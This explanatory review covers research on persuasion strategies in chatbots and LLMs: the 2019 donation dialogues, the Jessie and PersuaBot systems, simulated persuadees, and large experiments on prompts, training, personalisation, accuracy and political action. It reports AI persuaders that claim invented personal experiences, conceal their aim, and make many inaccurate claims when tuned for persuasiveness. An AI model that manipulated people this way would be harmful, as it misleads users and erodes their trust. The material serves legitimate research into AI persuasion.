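Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, returned to the question with all 1,017 conversations. They had three LLMs label every persuader turn from a set of 41 strategies in 11 categories, based mainly on Robert Cialdini's principles of influence and a 1967 list of ways to get people to comply. They also corrected for the number of tests.

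None of the 11 categories was significantly related to donating. A model given only the categories that appeared in two conversations, just one of which ended in a donation, identified that one 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding how positive and interested the persuadee sounded improved its predictions much more.

Two individual strategies stood out, one of which was inducing guilt. People donated in 33% of the conversations where the persuader tried this and in 56% of the others. The 2019 scheme could not have revealed this difference because it groups guilt with stories, empathy and anger as emotion appeals. But persuaders may resort to guilt when they are already failing. When guilt first appeared late in the conversation, only 16% donated, compared with 46% when it appeared early, and only the late group differed reliably from conversations without guilt. The three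 models also differed in how often they identified guilt. One labelled it in 104 conversations and the others in 35 and 36, with only 16 in common, although donations were lower by a similar amount in all three sets.

Reciprocity, or offering something in return, was associated with more donations (72% against 52%). In Petrova and colleagues' example, the persuader says "That's great!" and offers to match the persuadee's donation, apparently after the persuadee has already agreed to donate. The 2019 scheme classes an offer to match as self-modelling, which had no measurable effect. How effective a sentence appears therefore depends partly on which other sentences share its label.

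The new scheme treats questions about whether people know the charity or have given before as conversation management rather than persuasion. Practical details about donating seem to belong there too, so the 2026 analysis didn't test the one strategy that was significant in 2019.

Both analyses are more reliable about whether people donated than about how much. Wang and colleagues report an average donation of $0.35, and Petrova and colleagues report $2.17. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) gives an average of $39.74 for 300 of the conversations, with a median of $0.25. Since nobody could donate more than they were paid for the task, the $39.74 average probably comes from a few faulty entries.

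### How much of the scheme comes from the ELM

The 2019 paper makes little connection between these strategies and the ELM, although work on persuasive chatbots often mentions them together. Wang and colleagues discuss the theory only once, to support personalising messages, because a persuader who understands an individual can write something that person will want to think about.

The ELM also predicts that getting someone to think harder will backfire if the arguments are poor, as it did in the 1981 exam experiment. The theory therefore supports personalisation only when the persuader has good arguments, and the labels don't measure how good the arguments are.

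The paper doesn't assign any of the strategies to a route, and doing so would be hard. Credibility appeals include both a charity's high rating, which an inattentive person could use as a cue, and its achievements, which are an argument for giving to it. Donation information mostly helps people act on an attitude they already have. If foot-in-the-door works, it works through an earlier small commitment, which is neither an argument about the charity nor a cue to its merits.

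The researchers also did not measure how much the persuadees were thinking. The closest measure in their data is the questionnaire on decision-making. Logical appeals did not work significantly better on people who called themselves rational (the coefficient was −0.16). This is not evidence against the ELM, because a logical appeal can be a poor argument and so may fail to persuade someone who is using the central route.

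*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that the ELM models how the target processes a message, whereas a list of strategies describes what the persuader does. According to Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) in *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, the ELM is also of limited use for predicting whether a particular message will succeed. The ten strategies are better understood as a practical inventory of how people ask for donations. They can be useful without the ELM, but results about them should not be treated as evidence about its two routes.

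### What later schemes changed

Later researchers have kept some of the ten labels and dropped others. *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026) matches its own terms to the ten. A 2021 scheme by Chen and Yang, which *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) applies to messages by LLMs, has eight strategies and no question types. It adds politeness, reciprocity and scarcity, the suggestion that time or supply is running out. *Change My View?* (2026) built its categories from online replies instead of a theory. An LLM described each strategy in the replies in a word or two, producing over 1,700 phrases, which the researchers and the model then grouped into ten categories.

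Some newer schemes also have labels for misleading messages. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) includes categories for information bias and deception. In its charity task, 52% of sentences contained no strategy, 3% showed information bias and none were deceptive. In a hotel scenario, information bias rose to 23% and appeals to scarcity to 15%. A list drawn up from charity conversations would have no label for either tactic, and annotators using it might label a biased claim as a "logical appeal".

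Other researchers have dropped the rule of one label per sentence. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026) allows several. LLMs given no examples were only moderately good at identifying the techniques. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) has an LLM score each message from 0 to 2 on logos, pathos and ethos, Aristotle's terms for appeals to reason, emotion and the speaker's character. With this method, the report of 1,000 killed or injured children could score on both reason and emotion.

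Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, label the persuadee as well. At each turn, annotators record whether the person is negative, hesitant or positive about the proposal, and which of their concerns the persuader hasn't yet dealt with. This comes closer to the ELM, but it captures only the thoughts that people type. Ma and colleagues name the ELM as one basis for their nine strategies, but they group the strategies as socio-emotional, cognitive and interactive rather than by route, and reduce the three kinds of question to one.

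*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most explicit attempt to tie wording to the two routes. It scores a text on 15 dimensions, such as evidence, politeness and urgency, using 55 smaller features. A program calculates most of these by counting words and patterns. A text with r matching expressions per 100 words scores 1 − e^(−0.5r), so two matches give 0.63 and eight give 0.98. Anyone can trace a score back to the words that produced it, which is impossible with most neural networks. When people compared a high-scoring and a low-scoring text without knowing which was which, they agreed with the index 86% of the time.

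Gong and colleagues connect appeals to reason with the central route, and appeals to character and emotion mostly with the peripheral one. This fixed assignment contradicts Petty and Cacioppo's account. In describing one dimension, argumentation, Gong and colleagues themselves acknowledge that a large number of premises can work as a peripheral cue for less involved audiences, as the nurse's list of reasons did for Tom. The Index also doesn't assess whether a claim is true or an argument sound.

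Its scores predicted some outcomes much better than others. With pairs of arguments, the Index identified the one that crowd workers had found more convincing 78% of the time. On an online forum, it was right 59% of the time about which replies had changed the original poster's mind. Its accuracy was lowest, at 53%, on the only dataset with attitudes measured before and after reading. The published scores imply that about a third of the messages in that dataset counted as persuasive, so labeling every message "not persuasive" would have been right about 67% of the time.

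The Index also has no equivalent of the three persuasive inquiries. It counts questions under "engagement", along with personal pronouns and direct address, and engagement was associated with less persuasion in all four datasets. But those datasets consist of written arguments, in which questions are usually rhetorical. Gong and colleagues also caution that such surface markers may be poor proxies for how involved readers feel.

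## Chatbots built to use appeals and questions

A year after the annotated conversations came out, several of the same researchers built Jessie, a chatbot that used the strategies, and had it ask 790 people to donate to Save the Children (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020, *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*). Jessie contains no LLM. Its messages combine sentences the researchers wrote in advance with sentences human persuaders typed in 2019, so the source of a reply is fairly easy to trace.

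### How Jessie chose a reply

At each turn, Jessie sorted the user's message into one of 14 types, such as agreeing to donate or asking about the charity. It then looked up the next step on a fixed agenda and worded a reply to match. The classifier, adapted from the one built in 2019, picked the right type 62% of the time. Hand-written rules raised its accuracy to 84.1%.

The agenda began with a greeting and, for most users, some questions. Jessie then asked for a donation and worked through six appeals in the same order for everyone: credibility, emotion, logic, self-modelling, foot-in-the-door and a personal story. It explained how to donate right after its first request, and again whenever a user asked. If a user asked about the charity, Jessie answered and returned to the agenda in the same message. It skipped the remaining appeals once a user agreed to give, so only users who kept refusing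 heard all six, unless they left, which they could do after ten turns.

In a conversation that Shi and colleagues print, Jessie asks whether the user has kids. The user has two, and hates to think of any child suffering. Jessie handles that message as follows:

1. The classifier checks what type of message it is. It neither agrees to donate nor asks about the charity, so Jessie stays on the agenda.
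2. Jessie has no questions left, so the agenda moves on to the first request for a donation and the appeals.
3. To find an appeal, the program searches the 2019 conversations. It compares the words in the user's message with the words in the messages that human persuaders were answering, giving more weight to rare words. It takes the three closest matches and picks one of the human replies at random.
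4. The program joins the pieces. Jessie asks for a donation, says it isn't sure what it would do if it were raising its kids in Syria, and explains that the money would come out of the user's $2 payment.

The line about Syria suits a parent, presumably because somebody wrote it to one, and it implies that Jessie has children. Although credibility comes first on the agenda, the line includes nothing about the charity's record.

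The user then offers $1. Jessie classifies this as agreement, thanks the user and asks, "Any chance you would consider making a greater donation?" The user raises the offer to $2, the most anyone could give. This exchange is closer to real foot-in-the-door than most sentences with that label in the 2019 data. But Jessie was programmed to ask for more from everyone who agreed to donate, so the experiment can't show whether asking again raised any money.

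### The experiment with 790 people

Shi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of eight versions of Jessie. Half the participants saw the name "Jessie" before every message, and half saw "Jessie (bot)". Each half was split among four versions, in which Jessie asked no questions, two non-personal questions, two personal questions or all four. The non-personal questions were whether the user had heard of Save the Children and whether they had donated to a charity before. The personal questions were whether the user had kids and whether they knew about the dangers children face in conflict areas. Only the question about kids is very personal, and the 2019 scheme had counted the question about past donations as personal.

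Overall, 45% of participants donated, compared with 54% in the 2019 study, where humans did the persuading. The comparison is rough because the two studies recruited different people and paid them differently. There was also no control group, so the 45% doesn't measure how much the persuasion increased donations.

The questions did not significantly increase donations, and people who got no questions donated slightly more often. But with about 200 people for each set of questions, the experiment would have missed a true difference of ten percentage points about half the time.

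The study also tested only part of what questions can do, because Jessie used the same order of appeals whatever the user said. An answer could affect little more than which human-written sentence Jessie retrieved next. The result is evidence against asking questions for their own sake, but it doesn't show whether asking them and using the answers would help.

### Who took Jessie for a human

The "(bot)" label had almost no effect on whether people believed they were talking to a human. Of those who saw it, 36.1% said afterwards that they had been, compared with 34.3% of those who saw only "Jessie". Some people thought Jessie was human because of its heartfelt replies. Others decided it was a bot because it replied too quickly or kept asking after they had answered.

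Shi and colleagues therefore also compared participants by whether they thought Jessie was human. The odds of donating were about 55% higher among those who did. Asking personal questions seemed to help, compared with asking none, only in that group.

This finding is much weaker evidence than a randomised one, because the researchers assigned the label and the questions but not the belief. People formed their beliefs during the conversation, so refusing to donate could have made Jessie seem like a bot. Those who refused faced repeated appeals from a program that often misread messages, while those who agreed early had a short, pleasant chat. At 84.1% accuracy, about four in five conversations with ten user messages would contain at least one misreading, if errors were independent. More trusting people might also have been more likely both to believe Jessie was human and to donate.

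Personal questions raise a further problem because they can change who thinks the chatbot is human. One participant thought Jessie was human because it had asked whether they were a parent and seemed interested in their life. Suppose 100 people get no personal questions. Thirty think Jessie is human, and 15 of them donate (50%), while 30 of the other 70 donate (43%). Now suppose that personal questions don't change anyone's donation, but convince ten donors who would have thought Jessie was a bot that it is human. The "human" group now has 25 donors out of 40 (63%), and the "bot" group has 20 out of 60 (33%). Personal questions would seem to increase donations among people who think Jessie is human and reduce them among everyone else, although 45 people donate either way.

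Shi and colleagues also conclude that revealing Jessie to be a bot reduced donations. The analysis behind this result excluded everyone who disbelieved the name they saw. If the two groups were equal in size, it kept about 64% of the people who saw the label and 34% of those who didn't. Everyone left in the first group thought Jessie was a bot and everyone left in the second thought it was human, so the analysis again compares people by what they believed. The paper reports no overall effect of the label on donations for all 790 participants.

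In the same reduced group, people who thought Jessie was human had about twice the odds of giving a different amount than they had promised. Shi and colleagues suggest that people make generous promises to save face in front of another person. If so, people may promise more to a chatbot that seems human than they actually give.

### Letting a language model write the appeal

Jessie's designers had to supply every sentence it could use. With an LLM, they can supply the name of a strategy instead. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *The future of cognitive strategy-enhanced persuasive dialogue agents*, describe the general design. A predictor reads the conversation so far (H) and the user's latest message (Q), and chooses a strategy (S). It can also choose a topic and an argument. The language model then builds the reply word by word, giving each possible next word a probability:

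p(next word | Q, H, S, words so far)

In Jessie, choosing a strategy limited the reply to a set of prewritten sentences. With an LLM, choosing a strategy only makes some words more likely than others, so the model can stray from it.

*Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) describes PersuaBot, a chatbot built to deal with invented facts. An LLM drafts a reply with no list of strategies to follow, and only then splits the draft into sections and identifies the strategy behind each one. In the paper's example, the draft tells of a girl called Maria who went back to school thanks to Save the Children. The program labels this as telling an impact story, checks it against a collection of documents and finds no support for it. Deleting Maria's story would leave the appeal without one, so the program searches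 for a real story to replace it. It finds one about Maha, aged 10, and her sister Maya, 16, injured by a landmine in Yemen. If the user has asked a question, a separate step looks up the answer. Finally, the LLM rewrites the whole reply around the facts it has found.

The documents came from Save the Children's own website, so a "fact-checked" claim is one that the charity itself makes. This check rules out Maria but wouldn't reveal an exaggeration by the charity.

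Furumai and colleagues had 160 people role-play a conversation with one of four chatbots and rate it. PersuaBot scored 3.9 out of 5 for persuasiveness, against 3.5 for GPT-3.5 on its own and 3.3 for an older donation chatbot with hand-designed strategies. With 40 people per chatbot and ratings this varied, the 0.4 gap between PersuaBot and GPT-3.5 could be chance. The difference in accuracy was clearer, as 94.3% of PersuaBot's claims were supported, compared with 76.1% of GPT-3.5's. Participants did not have to decide whether to give money. Furumai and colleagues also note that participants assumed the chatbots were telling the truth, so made-up claims would not have lowered GPT-3.5's ratings.

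*Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* describes a simpler system that consists mainly of a prompt. The prompt gives GPT-4o the task, the conversation so far and a list of 31 strategies, with instructions to interpret the conversation, choose a strategy and then write the reply. The researchers compared this prompt with one that listed only the ten strategies from 2019 and another that listed none.

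GPT-4o also played the persuadees, 300 characters based on the profiles of people in the 2019 study. After each turn, a smaller model judged ten times how willing the character was to donate, and the persuader succeeded if most of the judgements were "donate". The success rate was 55% with no list of strategies, 76% with a list of ten and 83% with a list of 31. Among characters who started out firmly against donating, it rose from 8% with no list to 50% with the list of 31.

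No real person was the target of any of these conversations. Two people read them and preferred the version with 31 strategies to the one with ten 72.5% of the time, though their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.375). The success rate also counts stated willingness as a donation, although many people who promised to give in 2019 didn't. The longer list didn't produce much variety either, since emotional appeals and foot-in-the-door together made up nearly half of the messages in the best-performing version.

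### Programming the two routes

The list of 31 strategies also includes the ELM's two routes. It puts logical appeals, strong evidence and detailed information under the central route, and emotional appeals, personal example, and cues such as authority and popularity under the peripheral route. Like the *Persuasion Index*, it gives each technique a fixed route, which the theory doesn't do. It even classes getting people to reflect on their own thinking as peripheral.

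An older system followed the theory more closely by starting with the user's motivation and ability. *Persuasive Teachable Agent for Intergenerational Learning* (2016) describes an educational program that represents both as numbers, chooses which to improve, and selects a peripheral cue if either is low. It would treat Tom, who is cooking while a child wants his attention, differently from Ruth, who is having a quiet evening. *Artificial Persuasion in Pedagogical Games* (2016) gives the ELM as the basis for the same agent's reasoning. However, the implementation departs from the theory by including strong arguments among the influences on the peripheral route.

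Lyu and Terada (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion in Human-AI Dialogue*, combine the ELM with an LLM and a second theory, multi-attribute utility. Terada, Noma and Hattori explain in *Persuasion by Shaping Beliefs about Multidimensional Features of a Thing* that this theory treats a thing's value to someone as the sum of the values of its features. For example, a commuter might give a self-driving car +3 for the time it saves, −4 for the risk of a crash and −1 for the price, for a total of −2. More praise for the time saved may achieve little, but an argument that raises the crash score from −4 to −1 would bring the total to +1.

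Lyu and Terada's agent tailors its messages to each person's beliefs and values, and adjusts how much it relies on the central and peripheral routes. They tested three strategies, called Positive, Neutral and Negative, on 140 people who discussed fully autonomous vehicles with the agent. The Positive strategy improved people's rational beliefs about the vehicles and their desire to experience them. The Neutral strategy improved only beliefs, and the Negative strategy had no effect.

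An earlier study by the same group didn't find this effect on desire. According to Gifu University's *New Publication in IEEE Access*, virtual agents that answered people's objections to particular features of an object made them feel more strongly that they ought to accept it, but didn't make them want to use it more or think it was worth more money.

However, Lyu and Terada label their study as work in progress, and its 140 participants were split among three strategies, which means fewer than 50 per strategy if the groups were equal. An improvement under one strategy and none under another doesn't establish that the strategies differ in effect. The experiment also varied the strategy but didn't compare the system with and without the two routes, so it can't show what modelling the routes added. A change in desire also doesn't show which route people took.

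### Simulated persuadees

Developers use simulated users because they cost little and can talk to dozens of versions of a chatbot. But PersuaBot's developers noticed that their simulated users revealed more of their thoughts and feelings than real people, some of whom would just say, "No, I will not donate." The researchers behind the 31-strategy prompt first told their simulated persuadees to resist, but dropped the instruction because it made the replies biased and repetitive. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that in customer-service tasks, 49.0% of messages from a user simulated by GPT-4o were polite, compared with 15.3% of messages from people.

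In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) tested whether simulated users also decide like real ones. The data came from an LLM sales agent at a Chinese matchmaking service, which had talked to 2,790 parents of adult children, 793 of whom paid. Chen paused 374 of the real conversations at up to three points and had an LLM write the parent's next message. A second LLM placed the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale that runs from resisting to deciding to buy, with "considering" as the step just before deciding.

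| | Real parents | Simulated parents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resisting, among those who never paid | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| Considering, among those who never paid | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| Resisting, among those who later paid | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Considering, among those who later paid | 33.7% | 46.6% |
| Considering, after a sales pitch | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| Considering, after a neutral question | 3.5% | 4.7% |

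Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated one asked how much the service cost. In the last two rows, which matter most for comparing appeals with questions, the simulator greatly exaggerated interest after a pitch but hardly exaggerated it after a question. A developer who relied on it would overestimate how well pitching works, and an agent trained on such simulated users would learn to be pushy.

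Chen tried to fix this by telling the simulated parents that they might lose interest. This made them all more resistant, including those representing parents who went on to pay. The average error almost vanished because the simulator now overstated non-buyers' interest and understated buyers' interest, and the two errors cancelled out. The study covers one company, and no human checked the LLM's labels, although a different model as the judge gave a similar result.

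Errors that cancel out like this complicate the best evidence in favour of simulation. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) had the same LLM try to persuade people and simulations of them, based on profiles the people had written of themselves. A judge model rated the persuader's effect similarly on average, at 7.85 with the people and 7.50 with the simulations. These scores suggest that the simulations get the average about right, but they could still be wrong about which people are persuaded.

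Which persuader ranks best can also depend on the simulator. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* tested a persuader that just repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. It ranked second out of six against one kind of LLM persuadee and first against another, ahead of several leading models. It came last against a persuadee that stored its beliefs as probabilities and updated them by fixed rules after each argument. An LLM judge rated this persuadee about as humanlike as real people, but it was barely more accurate than the LLM persuadees when its final beliefs were compared with those of people who had started from similar ones.

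Some artificial persuadees are hard to persuade. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, the target was a scripted bot that changed its choice only if new information made another option better for it. The bot never volunteered its knowledge or values, so persuaders had to ask about them. OpenAI's o3 model succeeded 6% of the time and human persuaders 29%. When people took the bot's role, o3 succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%, but that difference was not statistically significant. o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values 4.7 times per game with the bot but only 0.4 times with people, perhaps because people often volunteered the information.

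## Experiments comparing strategies: opinions and actions

To find out which strategy persuades best, researchers have to assign strategies at random to a lot of people, since the differences between strategies are likely to be small. In the 2019 conversations, the persuaders chose their own strategies, and Jessie used the same appeals in the same order with everyone. A group based largely at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has run such experiments on political opinions and then on petitions and donations. Presenting facts was the most effective of eight strategies for changing people's opinions, but the least effective of eight for getting them to sign petitions.

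### Eight ways to argue about policy

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times. Each time, they discussed a UK policy issue with one of 19 LLMs, for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers prompted the model to argue for a particular side and randomly assigned it one of eight strategies. The table lists these strategies beside the ten that coders looked for in the 2019 conversations.

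| Prompt | What it asks the model to do | Closest match in the 2019 list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Present a lot of high-quality facts and evidence | Logical appeal; credibility appeals that cite a record |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the user's views and listen before arguing | The three kinds of question |
| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a narrative | Personal story; emotion appeal |
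| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones | None, though self-modelling offers one person's example |
| Moral reframing | Tie the position to the user's own core moral values | None |
| Debate | Mix techniques found in transcripts of UK parliamentary debates | Several appeals |
| Combined ("mega") | Use any or none of the above, as the conversation requires | The whole list |
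| Plain | Be as persuasive as possible | None |

An LLM that follows the storytelling prompt has to borrow or invent its personal experiences, as Jessie did when it mentioned its kids.

Conversations with the plain prompt moved opinions by 8.34 points relative to the control group. The information prompt moved them by 10.60 points, or 27% more. The second most persuasive prompt beat the plain prompt by 1.37 points, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the plain prompt.

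A strategy can still be useful even if it persuades less well than the plain prompt. A model told only to persuade can use facts, stories and questions as the conversation develops, so a named strategy has to improve on what the model already does, and a narrow instruction may limit that flexibility.

In deep canvassing, which began as a doorstep technique, campaigners ask people about their views and listen at length before making a case. Here it changed people's minds less than the information prompt did, although they didn't get bored and leave sooner. In one large batch of conversations, people sent an average of 7.7 messages to models with the deep-canvassing prompt and 6.6 to models with the information prompt. One possible reason it persuaded less is that conversations were limited to ten turns, so each turn of listening left one fewer for arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest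 another reason, that people may find an AI less empathic than a human. They caution that their results are about these strategies as LLMs carry them out, and don't show that listening or storytelling works badly in general.

The one-month follow-up found 36% to 42% of the GPT-4o effect remaining, but it pooled the strategies. It therefore can't show whether opinions changed by evidence last longer than opinions changed by stories. That comparison would be a good test of the ELM's seventh postulate.

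### What the claim counts can show

To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers had GPT-4o list all 466,769 fact-checkable claims the models made. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than ten with the other prompts.

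Prompts that produced more claims also changed opinions more. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anything from very weak to nearly perfect. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that claim density, the number of claims in a conversation, accounts for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the versions they tested, and 75% among commercial models. In the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, they found that people who made more claims were also more persuasive.

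This relationship is still a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment. The information prompt did cause the additional persuasion, because the researchers assigned prompts at random, but they didn't randomize the number of claims. If a charity told half its callers to give more reasons, those callers might also skip the small talk, sound better informed and choose more relevant reasons, and any of these could bring in the extra donations. Attributing the additional persuasion to the number of claims means assuming that the prompt didn't make the messages more persuasive in any other way.

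The study's figures allow a rough check on that assumption. The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training averaged 22.5 claims per conversation and moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 5.6 claims and 9.4 points for the average conversation. At 0.30 points each, the 17 or so additional claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 additional points, which fits the assumption well. But one training method, described below, added 2.32 points with only 1.15 more claims, which would account for about a third of a point at the same rate. The remaining two points must have come from something else, such as better claims or better timing.

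*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of facts more directly. GPT-4 tried to talk 1,290 Americans out of conspiracy theories they believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale with the usual prompt, and by 3.8 with a prompt that ruled out evidence and reasoned argument. The restricted model used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead, and made fewer than one specific empirical claim per conversation, compared with about 13 for the other versions.

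That result shows that some part of a factual case accounts for much of the persuasion, at least about conspiracy theories. It doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the restricted model also stopped using reasoning and almost never cited a source. A prompt that told the model to keep its replies short comes closer. With it, the model made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. At 0.30 points per claim, the short replies should have reduced belief by about 2.5 points less than the long ones. Instead, they reduced it by 13.8 points, slightly more than the long replies did. Given the statistical uncertainty, the short replies could have been up to 1.5 points less effective or 6.9 points more effective, so a loss of 2.5 points is unlikely.

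The rate of 0.30 points per claim found for British policy therefore doesn't seem to apply to conspiracy theories. Costello and colleagues think having the right counterevidence may matter more than having a lot of it. Neither set of experiments settles whether people weigh a chatbot's claims or merely notice that there are many.

Newer models may make more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion prompt on a subset of the same issues and found 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. The paper describes the newer model as the most obvious explanation, but it didn't compare models directly.

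### Training and personal data

Prompting is the easiest way to make a model more persuasive. Developers can also train it to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues compared two training methods.

The more successful method had a second model choose among at least twelve drafts, which made a small model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. The researchers built this second model, called a reward model, by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict a person's final opinion from the conversation so far. Choosing drafts this way added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3, averaged over a small and a large version of Meta's Llama.

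The other method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate examples. Training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. One possible reason is that a conversation can look persuasive because the person was easy to persuade, so a model that imitates it also learns some habits that had no persuasive effect. The 2019 data had a similar problem, since strategies could look effective because persuaders kept using them on receptive people.

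With commercial models such as GPT-4.5, using the reward model to choose among twelve drafts added just 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8, perhaps because the drafts were fairly similar. All the drafts also followed the same strategy prompt, so the reward model could not choose between, say, a story and a statistic. Choosing among drafts that use different strategies might add more.

Developers' ordinary training made a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the researchers believe the two are the same size. They couldn't observe what OpenAI had changed between the versions. They estimated that a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power as the largest models of the time would gain 3.19 points.

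Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found that imitation did work. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico and whether to keep the penny, and trained a small Llama model to write the texts in three stages:

1. The model learned to imitate conspiracy websites. The researchers needed this stage because the model kept refusing to write persuasively, even in a version modified to refuse less.
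2. It learned to imitate persuasive arguments.
3. It learned from pairs of arguments for the same claim to prefer the one that had changed readers' minds more.

Readers' agreement rose by an average of 0.103 scale points after stage one, 0.178 after stage two and 0.185 after stage three, compared with 0.056 for a neutral text. Imitating persuasive arguments improved the texts by 0.30 standard deviations, a modest but fairly clear gain, and the third stage added almost nothing.

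The two studies' findings on imitation conflict less than they seem to. Dalmiere and colleagues compared their trained model with one that had just been trained on text from conspiracy websites, which was easy to outperform, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues started from models that could already hold a competent conversation. The third training stage also reused the arguments from the second, so the model had little new to learn from it. That stage differs, too, from the 2025 reward model, which chose among the persuading model's replies without changing the model itself.

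The oddest result is that GPT-4's texts raised agreement by 0.055, no more than the neutral text did, even though Dalmiere and colleagues had told it to be persuasive and given it each reader's profile. In the 2025 experiments, by contrast, a single 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points. In the follow-up analysis of the same study by Dalmiere and colleagues, GPT-4 did better than the neutral text among readers with low, middling and high initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with equal averages. Dalmiere and colleagues also didn't publish their analysis plan in advance. The GPT-4 result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

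Personal data increased persuasion much less than many people have feared. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial opinion and reasons for it. In some experiments, they also used details such as age, education and party to train models or score replies. Across all the methods, personalization added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point.

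However, a model without the personal data could still read what the person typed. The comparison therefore measures only what the data adds to the conversation, and a person who explains their objections has already supplied much of the same information. Personalisation also helps only if different people need different arguments. The small gain suggests that the same arguments work on most people, which is another reason to doubt the trait-by-trait results from 2019.

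### The cost in accuracy

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers, who checked messages by only one of the 19 models. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, the threshold for accuracy.

The most persuasive set-ups were less accurate. The table shows the share of accurate claims made by the two most persuasive models with the information prompt and with the other prompts.

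| Model | Information prompt | Other prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The prompt had asked for high-quality facts. Asked for more of them, a model may simply run out of good ones.

Training produced a similar trade-off between persuasion and accuracy. The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but lowered their share of accurate claims by about two percentage points, while imitation raised accuracy by about five points without making them more persuasive. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the older one but 12.5 points less accurate. Better models weren't reliably more accurate, either. Larger models were more accurate among the Llama and Qwen models trained in the same way, but in the second experiment GPT-4.5 made a larger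 share of inaccurate claims than GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older.

In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation. Those combinations also produced four times as many claims, so a user would have seen nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. Among people who disagreed with the position at the start, these conversations moved opinions by 26.1 points.

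The evidence suggests that the falsehoods weren't what persuaded people. Once the researchers took the total number of claims into account, the number of inaccurate ones didn't predict persuasion. They also told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive, though this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In the 2026 comparison with humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, as one would expect if people can't easily tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

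False claims may therefore be a by-product of the search for persuasive ones. A campaign that wanted only the most convincing chatbot could end up telling voters many false things, even if it never asked the chatbot to lie.

### Petitions and donations

All of these figures are about opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether the same methods get people to act. They recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, and assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on causes including electoral reform, the treatment of mother pigs and child poverty. A commercial LLM, instructed not to reveal its aim, tried to persuade people to sign. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

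To sign, people who said they were willing had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and press a button. The researchers counted only those who finished. This avoids the problem in the 2019 study, where more than a third of the people who agreed to donate gave nothing.

In the first experiment, conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave the organisation behind the petition an average of £0.08 more from a bonus of between £0.50 and £4. When they could later redirect money raised for that organisation to another charity, the share who left it where it was rose by 11.3 points. The number of times people clicked a button to earn money for the cause rose by 2.3, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

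For the second experiment, with 9,950 people, the researchers chose eight strategies with a record of getting people to act. The average effect on petition signing was 19.7 points. The petitions and models also differed from those in the first experiment, so the larger effect can't be attributed to the strategies alone.

| Strategy | What the model does | Effect on signing (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
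| Combined | Uses any or none of the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Helps the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Leads the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Uses vivid images and injustice to arouse empathy and outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
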